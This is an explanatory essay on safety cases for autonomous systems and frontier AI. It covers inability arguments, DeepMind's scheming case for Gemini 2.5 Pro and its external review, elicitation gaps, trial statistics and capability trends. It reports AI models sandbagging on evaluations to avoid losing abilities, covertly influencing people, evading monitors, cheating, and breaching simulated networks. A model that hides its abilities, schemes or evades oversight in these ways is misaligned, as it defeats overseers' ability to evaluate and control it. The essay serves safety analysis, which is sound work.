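UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires companies to keep testing a safety case after deployment. They do this with safety performance indicators, which Fratrik and Nneji (2020) describe as a way to check whether the case's assumptions are true and whether field data match expectations. Koopman, who led the standard's development, defines them more strictly in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021). Each indicator has a threshold and is tied to a particular claim. If the data cross the threshold, the claim is false, regardless of the original evidence.

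Suppose a hypothetical safety case claims that a fleet enters at most one closed construction zone per million freeway miles, and the fleet drives 100,000 such miles a day. At that rate, if entries were independent, seven in one day would happen about once in 55 billion days. If seven do happen in one day, either the true rate is much higher than claimed or the entries are not independent, perhaps because cars with identical software met the same confusing row of cones. The company needs to revise its safety case either way, and it can do so before anyone is hit.

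The number of collisions is a lagging indicator, since it measures harm that has already happened. A leading indicator might be how often one sensor misses a pedestrian whom the others detect. Leading indicators give earlier warning, but someone has to show that they are linked to the harm.

The count can also be wrong. A car that does not recognise a construction zone will not report entering one, so the company needs another source, such as road crews or a map of planned closures. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) proposes "meta-SPIs" that monitor whether the indicators perform as expected. These would help with a faulty count, but not with an assumption that nobody has written down.

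A company could also abuse thresholds by choosing one so generous that its fleet never crosses it. UL states that its standard, UL 4600, sets no pass/fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that the people who write a safety case under UL 4600 also decide what "safe" means in it. An outside reviewer would have to notice that the threshold was too generous.

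### What carries over to software and AI

The factor of 1.5 can be applied only on a scale that includes both the expected load and the breaking point. A few software limits have such a scale. For example, the Ariane engineers could have required the horizontal bias to stay below 21,845, two-thirds of the largest value that would fit in the variable. The factor can't be applied in the same way to an AI model's test score, because a model that scores 70% cannot score 105%, and nobody knows what harm would correspond to 1.5 times its present ability. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. This is closer to a physical scale because four hours is twice two hours. But developers have no test for finding the time horizon at which a model becomes dangerous, as aircraft engineers do when they bend a wing until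 it breaks.

Only part of the nuclear stress test has this problem. Raising a flood metre by metre needs a scale, but engineers can assume that the back-up power has failed without using a scale or explaining the failure. Software engineers can likewise assume that a password has leaked or a monitor has stopped working, and ask what still protects people, so this is one of the more promising methods to borrow for AI.

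Envelope protection works for software when a mechanism can measure and control the relevant quantity, such as running time or network access. It cannot keep a model's general ability below a set level, because no instrument measures that ability while the model runs. Operational design domains have a related problem with any boundary that the system must detect itself.

Performance indicators are easy to apply to software with many users, because it produces plenty of data. They suit failures that are frequent and mild enough for a company to learn from them. If the first exceedance could be a catastrophe, an indicator that counts exceedances would register it too late to prevent the harm.

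Rules about changes require only a list of the properties the safety case depends on. Car makers know when they raise a maximum speed or add a type of road, because they make that decision, but an AI developer may not know which abilities a new round of training has added until someone tests for them.

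## How does an AI safety case argue that a model is unable to cause harm?

Before releasing a model, an AI developer can test it for dangerous abilities. If the model does badly enough, the developer can argue that it could not cause the harm in question even if a user, or the model itself, tried to. This is called an inability argument. The whole safety case then depends on a limit to the model's abilities, which developers almost always infer from test results because nobody can reliably calculate from a model's design what it will be able to do.

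### Infant, prisoner, honest man

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible safety arguments into four types and illustrates them with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant who cannot walk (inability), is in jail (control), or does not steal (trustworthiness). In the fourth type, deference, the head of a security firm says that the diamond is safe, which corresponds to relying on a credible AI adviser's opinion of another AI system.

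Clymer and colleagues expected developers to start with inability arguments and move through the other three types in order as models improved. Inability was a natural start in early 2024, when tests strongly suggested that models could not develop bioweapons on their own or survive profitably on the internet. They rated the argument as easy to use and potentially strong, but thought it would not last, because a model that could automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some of the abilities that the argument has to rule out.

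The strength of this argument depends on the safety margin, meaning how far the model is from being able to cause harm. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, is so weak that hardly anyone would expect it to cause a catastrophe. For a stronger model, Clymer and colleagues suggest also testing easier versions of the dangerous task to find the hardest version the model can complete. They want a large margin because users may later find better ways to run the model than the testers did.

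### From a cyberattack to a test score

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how an inability argument would work for cyberattacks. It starts with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it down.

The template first divides attacks into familiar kinds and new ones. A developer can list the familiar kinds and test for them. For new kinds, the template relies on the developer to watch for them after release, revise the safety case when one appears, and take the model offline if necessary. This part of the case depends on the developer's response rather than on the model being unable to cause harm. It fails if the harm arrives faster than the response, or if the developer has published the model for anyone to copy and so cannot withdraw it.

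For familiar attacks, the developer writes risk models, each naming an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's main example, a technical person with no security expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the AI model cannot raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

Goemans and colleagues would let the developer test only the easiest risk models, because a system that cannot help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with difficult ones. This inference works fairly well for people, whose skills tend to build on one another. It is less reliable for AI models, which can fail at tasks beginners find easy and succeed at tasks experts find hard. A developer who takes this shortcut needs some evidence that the order of difficulty is the same for the model as for people.

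The next step is to replace the attack with proxy tasks, which are safe to run and should reflect the dangerous ability. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which the player must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. One set tests finding weaknesses and another tests exploiting them. Each set has score thresholds, ideally based on how people at each skill level score with only internet search. These baselines are imperfect because volunteers may be less determined than real attackers. A developer under commercial pressure may also choose tasks that its model does badly on.

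In an invented example, apprentices set the threshold by solving 14 of 40 challenges (35%), and non-experts using the model solve 9. If the 40 challenges are a random sample of all the ones that matter, a score of 9 is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 38%. Because that range includes the apprentices' 35%, the developer would need many more challenges, or a much lower score, to rule out apprentice-level help.

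The developer must also decide how to run the tests. These can be human uplift experiments, in which people work on the tasks with the model's help, or automated evaluations, in which the model works largely by itself as an agent. Automated tests matter because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent that does better than the attacker would by chatting with the model.

### Did the testers get the most out of the model?

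A low score is reassuring only if the model could not have done better. The last step of the template therefore claims that elicitation was adequate, meaning that the testers' prompts, tools and training drew out as much ability as the risk model requires. Goemans and colleagues say this claim could fail either because the testers did not try hard enough or because the model deliberately underperformed (sandbagging).

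The effort needed to elicit a model's capabilities depends on the attacker. Limited prompting may be enough if the attacker is a novice, but if it is a state, testers need the best methods known, including tools such as a web browser, software that lets the model act in several steps, and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). They should keep refining these methods until more work brings little improvement. Even then, a state may have a private database of software vulnerabilities to train the model on, and some groups keep their best techniques secret. The template addresses both problems with conservative thresholds, which must leave a margin at least as large as the elicitation gap, the difference between what the model showed in testing and what it can do with better elicitation.

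Fine-tuning is also the main defence against sandbagging, because training a model on worked solutions should make it hard for the model to keep failing on purpose. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought that models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. Clymer and colleagues list ways fine-tuning could fail to reveal an ability. The model might be able to solve the task only by a method unlike the examples, the examples might be too few or too similar, the training might go wrong, or an advanced model might resist the training.

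*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) raises the more general objection that tests can show a model has at least a certain level of ability but cannot establish an upper bound. If that is right, the template's evidence cannot fully prove its conclusion. An observed limit can still be convincing when the margin is very large, as it is for GPT-2. The argument becomes unreliable when a developer treats the evaluated bound, the highest ability that tests have shown, as the model's actual limit and leaves little margin above it.

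The AI Security Institute, a British government body whose researchers helped write *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, thinks the template makes a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities. Confidence in the argument should fall as a system's scores approach the thresholds, because small errors in the tests or the thresholds begin to matter.

The template also makes it hard to judge how confident to be in a safety case, because it treats every claim as either true or false. If a case needed six independent claims and the developer were 95% sure of each, the chance that all six were true would be about 74%. Some of the template's claims have no supporting evidence, including the claim that weak effort and sandbagging are the only ways to underestimate a model. Goemans and colleagues label these claims as assumptions, so reviewers can at least see which ones to examine.

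### DeepMind's scheming case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind has published an inability argument about a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) argued that the model could not cause severe harm through scheming when used inside the company, even if its goals were misaligned. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) describe scheming as an AI system covertly pursuing misaligned goals while hiding its true capabilities and objectives.

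The argument has two premises. The first is that a model can cause severe harm by scheming only if it has both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which means knowing facts about itself and its surroundings and being able to use them. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. If both premises are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

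Phuong and colleagues based the standard for stealth on experience with employees. They reasoned that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company. A model under comparable oversight would therefore need the same rare skill to do either.

The second premise holds if the model lacks at least one of the two abilities. But the evidence for both claims comes from the same kind of test, so a model that was sandbagging could deliberately fail both sets of tests, much as a single input stopped both of Ariane 5's navigation units.

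DeepMind used five tests for stealth. In one, the model had to find an opportunity for subversion, act on it and hide what it had done. Another tested whether it could word prohibited content so that an automatic monitor would miss it. The other three involved breaking rules strategically over a longer task, a pattern in how the model was overseen, and covertly influencing a person's decision.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the first two of the five tests, which are the most informative because they test concealment most directly. But on two of the five, the comparison with humans favored the model. In the decision test, current models swayed people without being detected 35–56% of the time. The human baselines were few and noisy, and DeepMind advised taking them "with a pinch of salt".

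Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests were variations on a task that the model could not complete unless it noticed that it needed to change a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and getting information from logs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably find and use these hidden options. That might show a lack of awareness, but a model could also fail because it was bad at using tools or gave up too soon.

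### The external review

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the case in detail in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. They tried to show that the system was not safe, to counter the writers' confirmation bias. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft, but was otherwise little involved.

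The reviewers found no adequate description of the system. "AI model" could mean the language model alone, or the model together with its tools, memory and the software that runs it as an agent. They drew up their own description with eleven components, including the people who assign and check the work. DeepMind's tests had covered only one component, the language model. This limitation matters because a model that shows little awareness of its surroundings in a single test session may learn a lot about them if the deployed version has a memory.

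The term "internal deployment" was just as vague. It might have meant use by a few teams at Google DeepMind or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and controls Android, Chrome and Search.

The case also had no properly defined period of validity. DeepMind expected it to cover the model's immediate successors for four months, but gave no measurable condition under which it would lapse. A stated period matters even more here than for a nuclear plant, because the argument depends on the model lacking some abilities that its developer is working to improve. Planning, creativity and situational awareness all make a model more useful.

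The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the corresponding abilities in actual use.

The review also developed three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. The first is against relying on the tests, mainly because DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging and the tests covered too little. The second is against relying on human oversight, because DeepMind never said what that oversight consisted of, and AI systems can work faster and produce more than people can realistically check. The third is that tests of a product are not enough without evidence about the organisation behind it, such as how it controls updates and whether it will keep up its oversight under commercial pressure.

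Some of this criticism is harsh, because the reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or published it as research, and they held it to the stricter standard. DeepMind had also identified many of the defeaters itself. The reviewers also argue that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which no known method can demonstrate through black-box testing alone. By the statistical rule used for the railway's speed log, demonstrating that rate would take about 3 billion runs without a failure, so the argument counts against every AI safety case that relies only on such tests. The complaint about the missing system description is fair even if the case was only research, because without a description nobody can tell which systems the results apply to.

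### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The reviewers challenged the premise about stealth by looking for severe harm that nobody had needed to conceal. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

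The Knight Capital example does not meet the reviewers' own definition of severe harm. DeepMind had not defined the term, so the reviewers set a threshold of $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight lost less than $500 million, and nobody was physically hurt.

The CrowdStrike accident passes the threshold for severe harm, and it refutes one sentence in DeepMind's argument. The diagram of the safety case includes the claim that humans under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm", and at CrowdStrike they did. But the explanation in DeepMind's text is about sabotage, and nobody at CrowdStrike was trying to cause damage. The accident shows that a company's checks can miss a single disastrous change, but not that a saboteur could have produced one on purpose. A saboteur would have to know beforehand which change would both do the damage and pass the checks,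 whereas the accident only required one of a great many updates to be harmful and go undetected.

The example still weakens the case, because that foresight is a different ability from stealth. A model that understood the software well enough to find such a change could submit it openly, with an innocent explanation, and would need to hide very little. The amount of stealth needed also depends on the plan. DeepMind's premise is more plausible for months of research sabotage, which would require avoiding detection repeatedly, than for a single destructive update, which has to get through only once.

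A better test would be an insider who meant to deceive. In an appendix, the reviewers mention a trader at the French bank Société Générale, which lost billions of euros in 2008 after the trader hid unauthorised positions. Whether this case refutes the premise depends on whether the trader's stealth was "top human-level", a term DeepMind did not define precisely. If everyone who gets past the controls counts as top-level, no example could refute the premise.

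### The case revised for a robot maker

In August 2026, Barrett and Bloomfield published a second study with a partly new team, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, which tried to apply DeepMind's safety case. They imagined a company called RobotCorp, whose robots share workspaces with people in places such as car factories. RobotCorp wants to use Gemini 2.5 as a coding agent and rely on the developer's safety case, as manufacturers do with other components they buy.

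RobotCorp could not rely on DeepMind's safety case. The case ruled out only severe harm, while RobotCorp's limits were $10 million in losses, no deaths and at most one injury. The case also assumed DeepMind's own oversight, which a customer does not get when it buys the model. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the case was really a control argument, since the model was supposedly unable to cause harm only while people watched it in a particular way.

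Barrett and colleagues' revised case aims for less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm over three months. Half of that allowance is for human malice, a quarter for mistakes and a quarter (1 in 40,000) for scheming. For scheming that reaches people through the robots' software, the inherited inability argument is now only one of three supports, alongside physical safety measures on the robots that work even if the code is bad and checks on the code before it goes into a product. Barrett and colleagues expect to remove the inability argument from a later version. Of the 18 defeaters they list, 11 apply to this argument, and many of those 11 would be fatal if the case rested on inability alone.

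The revised case is far from finished. Barrett and colleagues have not explained where the 1 in 10,000 comes from. They also allot the whole 1 in 40,000 for scheming to the robots' software, which leaves nothing for harm the agent might do directly to RobotCorp's own systems. Because most of the evidence for the new controls does not exist yet, they changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more work on the controls. Relying less on inability made the case less fragile, but it also gave RobotCorp several new claims to prove.

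### Why developers argued from inability

The main attraction of an inability argument is that a developer can test what a model is able to do. A trustworthiness argument needs evidence about how the model would behave in situations nobody has tried, including ones where it might gain by behaving badly. A model with good intentions and one waiting for a chance to misbehave could give the same answers in every test. An inability argument avoids this problem by assuming the worst about the model's goals and addressing only whether it could act on them. The external review credits DeepMind's case with avoiding the harder problem of proving alignment.

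The argument is also useful because it is easy to challenge. Anyone who doubts that a model lacks an ability can try to elicit it, and one clear success disproves the claim. Sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities, weakens this advantage because evaluators must again consider the model's intentions.

Early in 2025, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported the prediction along with evidence that models were becoming too capable for the tests. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks, was released in July 2024. By September, an OpenAI model scored 75% on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, close to the human experts' score of about 79%. A developer can no longer use a test to argue that a model is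 safe once the model scores this high, although the score doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

Shlegeris was right about the direction, though the timing is harder to judge. DeepMind published its case for Gemini 2.5 Pro after the prediction, so developers were still making inability arguments during that year. By August 2026, Barrett and colleagues thought such arguments would probably no longer be viable for the most capable systems. They pointed to the stealth and situational awareness that an OpenAI agent had shown in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. DeepMind's case depended on its model lacking these two abilities. Inability arguments can still work for less capable models.

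The arguments that replace an inability argument also rely on claims about what the model cannot do. Clymer and colleagues describe a control argument as having the same structure, except that it claims the model cannot get around the safeguards. For example, a developer who can no longer claim that a model is unable to write sabotaged code may have to claim that it is unable to get that code past a reviewer, and would again have to show this by testing the model and seeing it fail.

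## How far can a model's real capability lie above its test results?

When a model breaks into a test network, its testers know it can do at least that much. They learn less if it fails, because they may have given it poor tools, stopped too soon or been unlucky. A test result is therefore a lower bound on capability. An inability argument needs an upper bound, so it depends on how far the model's real capability could exceed the result.

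Even the lower bound holds only for tasks like the ones in the test. If a model answers 60% of a set of security questions correctly, Barnett and Thiergart would expect a similar score on further questions from the same set. But attackers bring problems from outside the set, and they let the model use methods the testers never thought of.

### Settings that hold a model back

The elicitation gap can be very large. In early results from 2024 on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Barnett and Thiergart report that Project Naptime researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software through which a model uses tools and works in steps. It exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. A developer with a danger threshold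 of 50% would have thought the model was 45 percentage points below the threshold, when it could exceed it with better scaffolding.

Developers now train models to use tools, so newer ones may depend less on clever scaffolding. Barnett and Thiergart thought this might make elicitation easier but called the prediction very uncertain.

Several slightly weak settings can together make a test badly understate a model's ability. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) illustrate this in *Frontier Lag* with nine choices that affect a result, such as whether the model may reason at length and which tools it gets. If each choice independently preserves 90% of the model's ability, the test shows 0.9⁹, or 39%, of what the model can do. Using figures from published comparisons, they get about 12%. That figure exaggerates the loss from weak elicitation alone, because several of the comparisons also switch to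 an older model, and in practice one good setting can make up for a bad one.

Safety cases may cite academic papers as evidence of what AI cannot do. Gringras and Salahshoor's main finding is that the median paper tested models 10.45 points below the best one available at the time, and that this gap was growing by about 4 points a year. They measured it on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart on this index. The 10.45 figure is uncertain because most papers did not give the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that gave a date, the median gap was 3.52 points.

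Only about a fifth of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. Without that detail, a reader can't tell whether a failure comes from the model or its settings.

### Tools and training added after the test

A test result describes a model with particular training and tools, but the developer may keep training the model under the same name. In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on two simulated networks. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the newer version completed a 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version.

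Ten attempts are too few to draw a firm conclusion from the difference between the two versions. If they were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear about 37% of the time. The newer version's result on Cooling Tower, an industrial control network that no model had beaten before, is more informative. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A safety case that cited earlier failures on Cooling Tower could no longer rely on them, even though the model's name had not changed.

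A developer can retest its own updates but not everything that customers build around a model. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that a model can learn a missing skill from material in its prompt. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might complete the whole task with a good manual in its prompt.

### Tests that are too easy

No test can measure ability above its hardest tasks. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, reports that the OpenAI model of that name scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. The model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, in which case the original test was too easy to measure the model's full ability. Or the model may have seen the older flaws in its training data, in which case the 100% score overstates its ability.

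Time horizon estimates have the same problem. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, produces them by having people and models attempt the same software tasks. By early 2026, the best models could do most of these tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A safety case that requires a horizon below 24 hours would appear to have a twofold margin if it cited only the 12-hour estimate, but the data are also consistent with a horizon well above 24 hours.

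Adding longer tasks narrows the interval. METR (2026) had already raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 that January. But calibrating long tasks takes a lot of labour, because skilled people have to do them first. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would use 3,200 hours of expert labour, and the new tasks might be too easy for the best models within a year.

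A tenfold margin in task length could be thin or substantial, depending on where it begins. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

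### What no success in 300 trials shows

A model may have a dangerous ability but succeed so rarely that a short test misses it. Suppose its true success rate is *p* and it makes *n* independent attempts. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the success rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The earlier figures for the railway's speed log and the Ariane 4 flights come from this rule. For 300 failures in 300 trials, it gives an upper bound of about 1% on the chance of success per attempt.

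Even a 1% success rate matters when users make many attempts, because the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. That is the worst case consistent with the trials, and the likely figure is lower. If we assume that every success rate was equally likely before the trials, the 300 failures imply a 25% chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts. Either figure is far too high if one success could kill people.

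If a developer wants the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts to stay below 5%, the success rate per attempt has to be below about 0.005%, or 1 in 19,500. To show this with 95% confidence, testers need about 58,000 trials without a success. The number of trials needed grows in proportion to the number of attempts users will make, at about 58 trials per attempt, so a million attempts would require 58 million trials.

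A developer may be able to afford 58,000 trials on short questions with automatic marking, but not on long tasks. When AISI (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network, the median cost of one run was $168. At that price, it would cost almost $10 million to run 58,000 trials of one task on one network.

Most tests of long tasks use far fewer runs. If a model fails all ten of its attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 26%. A model that breaks in on an average of one attempt in ten would fail all ten attempts 35% of the time.

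### When trials are not independent

The formula assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the conditions users will create. Testers often run a few tasks many times instead. If they run ten versions of a task 30 times each, they have 300 trials. But if a model that fails a version once will always fail it, they have only ten independent results, and the bound is 26% instead of 1%.

Attackers also choose their approach, whereas a formula for random trials bounds only the average success rate. Suppose one in every thousand ways of asking always works and the rest never do. The average success rate is 0.1%, within the 1% bound, and 300 random requests would all fail 74% of the time. An attacker who finds a way that works can use it at every attempt and share it with others. Attackers who haven't found one can still learn from their failures, so their fiftieth attempt may be much better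 than their first.

Dependence between attempts sometimes favours the developer. If 100 people copy the same poor method from a forum, the chance that any of them succeeds is closer to that of one attempt than of 100 independent ones. But developers can't rely on this because they don't control what people try.

Running more trials under the same conditions does not show how the model will perform when conditions change. If a customer connects the model to a new tool, its success rate may change, and the 300 earlier failures are evidence about the model without that tool.

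### Models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging invalidates the statistics, because one decision by the model can produce all 300 failures. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet documents stating that its developers would remove its arithmetic ability if it scored highly on arithmetic. Its accuracy on multiplication problems dropped from 99% to 34%. The setting was artificial and the task harmless, but a developer who saw only the 34% would have badly underestimated the model's arithmetic ability.

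Testers can look for signs of sandbagging in the text that a model writes while reasoning. METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5 this way before release, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). An AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning and caught the model cheating in many cases, but METR concluded that it was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI also completed an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. This evidence is useful only if the model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers and the developer completes the checklist accurately. METR expected the method to need considerable work as models improved.

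Training the model on correct solutions is a more direct remedy. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), one team trained several models, some of which hid their abilities, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones did. Training on correct solutions consistently brought out the hidden ability, sometimes with a single example. It also improved some of the honest models, so an improvement after training did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters little for a safety case, which needs the higher score whatever the reason for the lower one.

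This remedy requires someone who can write the correct solutions. Barnett and Thiergart note that nobody can supply examples of an attack that people haven't yet discovered, so training on such examples cannot draw out abilities beyond the testers' own.

### How quickly the bounds have moved

A safety case meant to cover a developer's next model as well as its current one also has to allow for progress between them. When METR published its first paper on time horizons in March 2025, the best public models had a horizon of about an hour. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the horizon at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

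Models' time horizons are doubling faster. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The new figure is about 110 days. A twofold margin in time horizon would have lasted seven months at the historical rate, and now lasts about half as long.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, an error of that size equals more than four months of progress.

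Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to judge the pace from a single result. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a middle range of 15 to 40 hours. By March, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, she thought that forecast was much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours falls within her original range, although METR measured it on different tasks.

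In cybersecurity, AI models beat AISI's hardest test much sooner than AISI expected. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had been through a security review and contained no planted route for an attacker. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised it, but by 1 December, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra had both done so without human help in every completed run.

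Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that AISI had expected the test to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". AISI had already cut its estimated doubling time for cyber capability from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to gentic.news.

In the Zero Energy test, the models' cyber safeguards were off, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than they should have had. A real company's network could be harder to compromise for any of these reasons. The number of runs was also small. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, counts 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 78%. Even that rate would rule out an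 argument that the model lacks the ability under these conditions.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, reports a similar jump in finding flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges at the top level. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. The difference may be chance, but it is a reason to doubt the assumption in some inability arguments that a model that fails at easy attacks will also fail at difficult ones.

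A new model's ability can be well above what the trend in time horizons predicts. Cotra notes that Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, appeared only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, whose horizon was about 5 hours. At the historical doubling time, that increase should have taken almost nine months. Both estimates are rough, but a safety case that used the trend to argue that the horizon would stay below 10 hours for six months could have failed in less than three.

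### Where tests overstate ability

Models can also do worse in real use than in tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models real tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

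Part of the explanation is that models are weaker at work that is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Developers can train a model more easily on tasks where a computer can check the result, as with most coding and mathematics.

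How much an inability argument can discount high benchmark scores depends on the harm. Steering a company's research over many months would need judgement, and a developer could reasonably argue that benchmark scores exaggerate a model's ability to do it. Breaking into a computer is much more like the tasks models are best at, because an attempt clearly succeeds or fails. A safety case about cyberattacks should not discount a high test score just because the same model is mediocre at office work.

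### Can a test ever give an upper bound?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds because testers have no principled way to know when they have drawn out everything a model can do. They can stop when new methods no longer improve the results, but they may only have run out of ideas. Before Project Naptime, a team could have stopped at GPT-4 Turbo's score of 5% and mistaken it for the model's limit.

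No number of failed attempts can prove that a model would also fail with a method nobody has tried. But a safety case only needs a bound on what particular people could do with the model, using the tools available to them, until a stated date. Whether tests can establish that bound is less settled.

Stronger elicitation is the most direct way to bound the gap between a model's test results and its real capability. Testers can use a version of the model without safeguards, train it specifically for the dangerous task and spend more than most attackers could afford. If they still fail, a less well-equipped attacker probably will too. Barnett and Thiergart accept this reasoning in principle for the misuse of existing models, though they thought the evaluations available when they wrote were extremely likely to miss something.

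The testers' advantage disappears if the developer publishes the model's weights or someone steals them, because attackers can then train the model too. A state may also have better specialists than the testers. If the concern is a misaligned model acting on its own, the testers would have to be better at drawing out the model's abilities than the model is at using them.

Forecasting can extend a bound on rare behaviour to more trials than were run in testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each request was to produce a harmful output, even when the chance was too small for the output to appear in a normal test. They found that the highest chance in a sample of requests grows predictably with the size of the sample. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1 in 10 million chance of producing a harmful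 reply, the riskiest of 1,000 a 1 in a million chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 a 1 in 100,000 chance. If the pattern continues, 10 million requests will include one that produces a harmful reply 1% of the time.

The forecasts held for up to about 1,000 times as many requests as had been tested, which would make the 58,000-trial problem much easier to manage. But the method assumes that later requests resemble the sample, so it can predict what ordinary users will come across, but not what happens when an attacker searches for the worst request or adds a tool that changes all the probabilities.

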